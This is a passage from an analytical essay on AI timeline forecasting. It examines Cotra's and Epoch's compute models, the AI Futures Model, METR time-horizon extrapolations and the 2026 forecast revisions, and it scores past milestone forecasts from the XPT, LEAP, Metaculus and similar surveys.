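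The XPT happened to include questions on all three trends. In 2023, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the median superforecaster's answers into Cotra's model. Forecasts for 2024 and 2050 of computing prices and of spending on the largest AI experiment supplied the starting values and growth rates. For example, a forecast that rises eightfold over those 26 years implies a doubling time of 8.7 years. The algorithm question matched the model less closely, because it was about how efficiently AI could learn to classify a standard set of images by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar and the institute extended the implied trend to 2100 and to AI of every kind.

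With these inputs, the model gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. A straight line through those two points puts the median in the late 2080s, about four decades later than Cotra's original median. Extending the line backwards gives a little under 20 percent by 2050, less than half Cotra's figure.

But Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the most influential input, how much computing a transformative AI would need, because no XPT question covered it. Someone who thinks the requirement is much lower could change only that distribution in Cotra's model and get a median of about 2030. The superforecasters' answers matter much less to someone who rejects Cotra's distribution than to someone who accepts it.

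### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which describe how an AI system's errors fall as developers train it with more computing power. Hadshar repeated the experiment with this model. The table shows the inputs that changed and the results. The growth figures are ranges that cover 80 percent of the probability for Epoch AI and 90 percent for the XPT groups.

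| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, in factors of ten a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

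Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. At 11 percent a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, spending nearly triples in ten years. At 34 percent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it grows almost nineteenfold. Some XPT teams had argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would keep it low. Epoch AI estimated that the cost in 2023 was already well above the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024.

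The superforecasters' direct answer for 2070 in the follow-up survey was 3.75 percent, far below the 35 percent their inputs gave in Cotra's model and the 53 percent they gave in Epoch AI's. They didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because Cotra's model is about when a developer could afford the training, while the survey was about growth in the world economy. But if such growth can't happen until the training is affordable, a superforecaster who accepted the 35 percent would have to think that the growth had only an 11 percent chance of arriving by 2070 even if the training became affordable by then. It seems likelier that most of them would reject the models, even though they supplied the inputs.

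### From automated coding to superintelligence

By 2025, there was another way to estimate what advanced AI would require. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses trends in benchmark results in place of comparisons with the brain. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that it published in April 2025. Its model has four main milestones:

- **Automated coder (AC).** AI can do all of a leading company's coding. The company would sooner lose its whole team of software engineers than give up AI for coding.
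- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** AI also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Human researchers are then obsolete.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

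These milestones are connected by effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It grows when a company buys more chips or finds better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding. Automated coding speeds up research by letting the company set up experiments faster, and faster research makes the software more efficient.

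The company still needs computing power to run the experiments, which limits the gain. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computing power for experiments. Making the researchers four times as productive then only doubles the speed. Better research taste avoids part of this limit because the company learns more from each experiment.

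Once AI has replaced the human researchers, the pace of progress depends on whether each doubling of its contribution to research takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings takes 3.3 years in total. If each takes 120 percent as long, the first five take 7.4 years. The model behind *AI 2027* has a ratio of roughly 70 percent. The median in December 2025 was 120 percent, counting only improvements in research taste. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

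The simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a range, run the model, record when AI reaches each milestone, and repeat this many times. A run with fast algorithmic progress tends to reach every milestone early, so the dates depend on one another without anyone having to specify a joint probability. The last steps are the least reliable, and the AI Futures Project describes its translation from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

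### Extrapolating the time horizon

Until August 2026, the model's date for the automated coder depended mainly on METR's time horizon. Without the model's refinements, the calculation is short. If the horizon is now h hours, doubles every d months and must reach H hours, the wait in months is

d × log₂(H / h).

If the time horizon at 80 percent success is 3.1 hours in May 2026, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, then the horizon must double log₂(2,000 / 3.1), or 9.3, times. It would reach 2,000 hours in June 2029, a little over 37 months later, if each doubling takes four months, or in August 2030 if each takes 5.5 months.

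Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right threshold. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AI would need a 100-year horizon. The table includes both horizons.

| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | April 2028 | January 2029 |
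| 2,000 hours (one year) | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | January 2030 | May 2031 |
| 200,000 hours (100 years) | September 2031 | September 2033 |

Tripling the threshold to 6,000 hours adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by six to nine months. Even Kokotajlo's two extreme thresholds, which differ by a factor of 1,200, give dates only about three and a half years apart with the faster doubling time. Because growth is exponential, a bad guess about the threshold shifts the date fairly little. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling.

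The forecasts from the LEAP survey show how much the estimated date depends on the growth rate. If the superforecasters' implied doubling time of 10 to 20 months continued, AI would reach 2,000 hours between 2034 and 2042. The experts' implied doubling time of at least two and a half years gives a date of about 2050 or later. If respondents never worked out the growth rates their forecasts imply, an analyst who put those rates into a model would magnify any error in them.

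The type of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50 percent time horizon about 20 times higher than on METR's tasks for software tasks whose results are inexpensive and easy to check, and two or three times lower for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the faster pace. So a threshold of 2,000 hours has no clear meaning until the forecaster specifies the type of task. An automated coder has to do all of the work, including the parts that are hard to check.

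Past growth may not continue either. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's revised estimates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. But it predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and can't keep that up once it takes a large share of their computing budget. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. If the doubling time in the example were four months for the first two years and then rose to seven, AI would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours in April 2030, ten months later than with no slowdown.

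### If each doubling is faster than the last

The AI Futures Project preferred a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It argued that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does.

Suppose the first doubling after May 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. AI then reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours after 25 months, in June 2028, a year earlier than with steady doubling. The choice of threshold hardly matters in this case, because reaching 6,000 hours takes only two more months and 200,000 hours arrives in early 2029. The infinite series of doublings takes 4 / 0.1, or 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

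Those 40 months don't depend on the starting horizon. If AI could do only three-second tasks in May 2026, the same assumption would still give an infinite horizon by September 2029. Choosing this curve therefore nearly fixes the date, and the measured horizon has very little effect on it. Even if the horizon must become infinite, growth needn't speed up steadily on the way. It could stay exponential for years and then jump after some new invention.

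With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to exponential growth in December 2025 delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential version gave 2030. The model's builders use the faster curve themselves, but visitors to its website can select an exponential curve or a slower one. In their model, the horizon grows with effective compute instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips or investment would slow its growth.

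Corrections to the model's structure have mattered even more than new data. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the version behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a milestone similar to the automated coder, while the December 2025 version gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, which make each software improvement harder to find than the last, and had a bug in how it filled in the years between the present and full automation. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another year.

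When the old model's median was December 2028, Lifland set his own at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. For the same reason, he set his median at mid-2032 when the new model's was late 2030. Adjustments like these are hard to justify in detail, but the first was in the right direction, since the group's corrections to the model also moved its median later.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

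The group planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The table shows when each of three forecasters expected the automated coder to arrive, with 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where available.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Nov 2027 (Jan 2027 – Apr 2030) | Jan 2030 (Jun 2027 – Oct 2070) | Jan 2029 (Jan 2027 – Jan 2050) |

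In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster progress in coding. Newer models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his horizon threshold for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

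In the simple extrapolation, these changes lower the threshold from 6,000 hours to 2,000 and shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together they bring the date forward from May 2031 to June 2029. The shorter doubling time alone would bring it forward by 16 months and the lower threshold alone by about nine. The two changes aren't entirely independent, because Opus 4.6 helped establish the faster trend and its performance was also the reason for the lower threshold. Using the model for both is reasonable if it was more useful than its horizon suggested, but if Kokotajlo was simply impressed by the long horizon, he counted the same evidence twice.

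In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. It was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, and people disagreed about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Their update added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which is easy to measure, although there is no obvious revenue at which coding becomes fully automated. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

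An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of this method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is now u, must reach U, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift reaches the threshold in May 2028. The full model's median threshold is 32, which adds less than four months.

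The threshold is less of a problem than before, but the current uplift is now in doubt. In an earlier study, METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

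Staff surveys are weak evidence for such an important input. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

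Lifland and colleagues accepted that employees probably overestimate the uplift, but argued that the trend could still be informative. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. After correcting for one unusually strong model, they put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. This growth rate is still right if employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor. But they may well have become more enthusiastic over those months, while coding agents were improving so quickly, and that would make it wrong. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

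All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their settings, apart from Lifland, who had seen the output of the simple uplift model. That reduces the risk of adjusting one method to fit another. The agreement is still less encouraging than it would be among three independent forecasts, because the same person chose the settings for each method, and rapid progress in coding pushes up the time horizon, the uplift and the revenue together.

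### November 2026: conditioning on an observed speed-up

Each run of the model also estimates how much AI is already speeding up AI progress, and in November there was an outside estimate to compare this with.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

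From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get a similar number is to take 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Under the square-root rule used earlier, with no extra computing for experiments, research labour would have to become almost three times as productive to speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, so this is a bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

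The result was surprising because less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

The group responded by conditioning the model on the new estimate, which meant keeping the simulations that matched it and discarding the others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are fast and 800 are slow, and 30 of the fast runs and eight of the slow ones have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Fast runs were 20 percent of the original set, but they are 79 percent of the 38 runs kept, so the forecast dates move much earlier. This is Bayesian updating, and it works even for a model too complicated to solve with a formula.

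In the filtered simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. One reason is that the runs with a large enough speed-up usually had AI that matched a median human researcher in research taste by September 2026. Another is that further automation kept speeding up progress in these runs.

The group then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because a second observation constrains the growth rate. If the speed-up went from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the excess over 1 doubled every 3.3 months. If it had been only 1.1 in May, the excess would have doubled every 2.1 months, and the next milestones would come sooner.

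As a check, Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extrapolated at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software-research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
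| Self-reported uplift in research labour | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which suggests their dates are too late. But the last method relies on self-reports, which may be too optimistic. The forecasters weighed these results with other evidence, and all of them now think the milestone is likely to arrive during 2027.

### How far one estimate should move the forecast

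Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings are uncertain. But an outcome that the model gave less than a 4 percent chance is also evidence against the structure. Suppose someone was 90 percent confident in the model, which gave the outcome a 4 percent chance, and put the other 10 percent on a rival explanation that gave it a 30 percent chance. After the outcome, the weights are 0.9 × 0.04 for the model and 0.1 × 0.30 for the rival, so confidence in the model should fall from 90 to 55 percent. The rival's implications for 2027 then matter nearly as much as the filtered simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong and considered changes to its structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

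They also filtered the simulations using a single figure, although METR's estimate was uncertain. The measured growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, but alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports a ratio of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.4 implies that AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.3, compared with 1.7 for a ratio of 1.9. It would be better to keep all the simulations and give more weight to those that fit METR's estimate well, so that the result reflects the whole range.

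Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty by examining the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed which of them depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

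The 80 percent share is particularly important because the model depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had found that computing for training explained little of it, but experiments use computing too. If AI's share were 40 percent instead of 80, the same doubling would imply an AI speed-up of only 1.3. Growth from buying chips also doesn't speed up further growth the way automated research might.

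Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but think progress elsewhere will be slower because AI needs data from the outside world. METR studied only AI research, so its report shouldn't change their minds about this step. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 depends on it. The objection seems right about the evidence, though it doesn't show that the step will be slow, and it applies to a part of the model that its builders had already described as very rough.

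Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worried that some people were now overreacting. He also complained that forecasters should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress inside their companies. That complaint is fair for anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts, because they should have included most of the update in their forecast before the report came out. But a forecaster who suspected the companies of exaggerating had a good reason to wait for an outside estimate and could learn a lot from it.

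Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, but thought it very unlikely that these would overturn their main conclusions. Their forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but Metaculus' general-AI question does not. Comparing their dates with the Metaculus median of April 2030 therefore requires allowing for the chance of a slowdown, which lowers the probability of every early date.

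## Scoring milestone forecasts and correcting the overall date

As milestones are reached or missed, a forecaster can compare forecasts with results and use the errors to correct the overall date. By late 2026, enough questions had resolved to make this worthwhile. Most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts. But they had been right about some other things, and a few well-known forecasts had predicted much faster progress than occurred.

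### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT participants made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what happened.

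| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here because they expected more technological progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because that same expectation made the experts less accurate on climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

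Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the extended trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, anyone forecasting a benchmark should probably start from the trend line and have a reason for departing from it.

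Earlier contests had shown the same pattern. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

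### LEAP forecasts and the results so far

LEAP panelists underestimated AI progress even though they started forecasting in 2025, after several years of rapid advances. Todd, who joined the panel that August, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

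The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, went wrong even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33 percent. However, this five-year error reflects only a handful of problems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

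The panel forecast that METR's time horizon would be 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, but it reached that range while the survey was still open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd says the time horizon reached that level in April. If he is right, part of the panel's error came from a delay in measurement, because panelists started from a published baseline of 1.5 hours that was already out of date.

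Forecasts of AI's commercial use were too low as well. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in percentage points, although low benchmark scores often grow by a constant factor. With that kind of growth, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, and a forecast of another couple of points the next year would be too low. This growth has to stop as scores approach 100 percent.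 Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected both mistakes.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error in any of these surveys was the 2054 median for AI solving a famous open problem, which AI Impacts got from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. The median alone doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought such an early solution was. A researcher with a median of 2054 who believed the chance was the same every year would have put the probability of a solution by September 2026 at about 4 percent.

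Other groups expected a solution sooner, but not that soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5 percent probability before 2030. Only 17 people had answered. The criteria require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Publication could take years, so some of the forecast delay was for publishing. The independence requirement could matter too, because a person might work with the AI. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), this happened in November, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the Riemann hypothesis,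 a Millennium Prize problem, with the company's internal models.

### What forecasters got right or expected too soon

Forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Todd had predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as before, and he counts this among the things he and most others got right.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their forecasts had a more mixed record than those in the XPT or LEAP.

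| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
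| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Participants came mainly from the newsletter and social media following of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They clearly overshot only on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, although their short timelines might have suggested they would overshoot on every question. Their FrontierMath forecast depended partly on when they answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24 percent by the end of 2024, which exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before that result. Those who answered later gave much higher numbers.

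Some well-known people have publicly predicted much faster AI progress than actually occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions by September, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd judges AI company leaders more favorably. He thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

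### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus (2023) reviewed the 152 AI questions that had resolved on its site. On the 64 yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, which is a little better than the 0.25 someone would have scored by always saying 50 percent. The other 88 questions were about dates or quantities. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "by 2024" or "by 2025". The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated all the allowed answers as equally likely.

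Those scores don't show whether the community expected too much progress or too little. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked for bias in either direction across 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. There was none overall, because Metaculus's underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, possibly by chance.

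Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast. Some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and a six-month count of papers can depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. Still, the contrast is a good reason to score different kinds of milestone separately, because an average over all of them could look unbiased even if every forecast that mattered for the timeline underestimated progress.

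When Metaculus overestimated progress, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. A calibrated forecast would have four times as many results between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, so in these cases the forecasters were overconfident as well as too optimistic.

### Why early results mislead

A forecaster who checks only resolved questions can get the direction of the error wrong. In July 2021, Metaculus had 41 questions about when some AI development would happen, and seven had resolved. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found that six of the seven developments came earlier than the median forecast, five of them before the lower quartile. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that the forecasters' dates were too late.

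Scoring only the open-date questions that have already resolved can make forecasts look too late, because a question can resolve in its first few years only if the event comes early. Imagine 100 questions with perfectly calibrated forecasts, each with a median ten years away. After two years, perhaps ten of the events have happened. All ten came before their median dates, and nobody can yet count any of the other 90 as late. This bias fades only as the later dates arrive, which will take decades for questions about the 2040s.

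The remedy is to include the unresolved questions. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecasters gave to event i happening by today's date t, the number of events they expected by now is

F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t).

The forecaster compares the expected number of events with the number that happened. Dillon's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Of the 41 questions, forecasters had given five at least a 75 percent chance of resolving by July 2021, two a chance of 50 to 75 percent, and four a chance of 25 to 50 percent. The lowest probability in each range gives an expected total of at least 5.75 events among these 11 questions. Only four had happened. So forecasters had, if anything, expected progress too soon, the opposite of what the resolved questions suggested.

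The sample is too small to be sure, and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved already. Delays in resolving questions also create a bias. Someone who wrote many AI questions told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he still hadn't done so 18 months later.

Questions with fixed deadlines avoid the problem as long as the analyst waits until the deadline to score them, since only a "yes" can arrive early. Dillon also examined 41 yes/no questions of this kind. Forecasters expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did.

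The same selection bias affects the XPT results. The Olympiad question was about the year of AI's first gold medal, so it could be among the questions resolved by mid-2025 only because the medal came early. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' average probability from 9.7 to 12.2 percent and the experts' from 24.6 to 30 percent. The benchmark forecasts were still too low, but by a little less.

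The same caution applies to the researchers' forecast of 2054, which is memorable because AI reached that milestone 28 years early. A fair review would check every milestone in that survey and count the ones researchers expected by now that haven't happened.

### Why more milestones don't cancel the error

Errors in benchmark forecasts are correlated. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI companies are improving their models will predict milestones too late in mathematics, programming and reading comprehension alike. If the errors were unrelated, a timeline built from many milestones would be fairly safe, since some forecasts would be too early and others too late.

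Suppose each of n milestone forecasts has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of two years and are uncorrelated, averaging ten milestones reduces the typical error from two years to about seven and a half months. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is still almost 18 months, and a hundred milestones would reduce it only to about 17. At that correlation, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones.

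This also affects how much we can conclude from a run of misses. If the four XPT results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000, which would be very strong evidence against their forecasts. But if one unexpected burst of progress caused all four results, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3 percent, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. Similarly, the chance that so few of Dillon's 17 developments would occur (11 did) is about 2.5 percent if the questions were independent, but a general slowdown could have affected most of them.

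Because errors on different milestones have causes in common, early results can help to correct later forecasts, including the date of general AI. If the errors were unrelated, we could learn nothing about that date from a bad forecast of this year's benchmarks.

### The pace multiplier

One way to make this correction is to measure how fast events are moving compared with a written scenario. Kokotajlo describes four steps. The forecaster writes down a detailed and concrete path for the future, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the path to match. In its simplest form, the pace for each prediction is

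pace = time the scenario allowed / time it really took.

*AI 2027* forecast that an AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October, six months later. Progress on this measure was a third as fast as forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for a range of measurable predictions in February 2026 and put the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. The predictions differed widely:

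- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had AI rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The extent to which AI was speeding up AI research was well behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how large the effect had been at the start.
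- METR's time horizon was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The first figure uses a trajectory that the group later calculated from its old model, and the second uses the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the forecaster combines the individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they thought this was a worse guide.

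By July, new data had raised Lifland and colleagues' estimate to about 75 percent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Some of the rise may have occurred because they left old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, out of the August grading.

To turn a pace into a date, the forecaster stretches the scenario from its starting point:

date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

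*AI 2027* has AI take over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of that pace, the 21 months become about 32, which moves automated coding to December 2027.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
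| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The table assumes that the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, so they moved the 65 percent dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo treated the method as minor evidence. In August it led him to move his own date for automated coding one month earlier.

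### Where a constant pace fails

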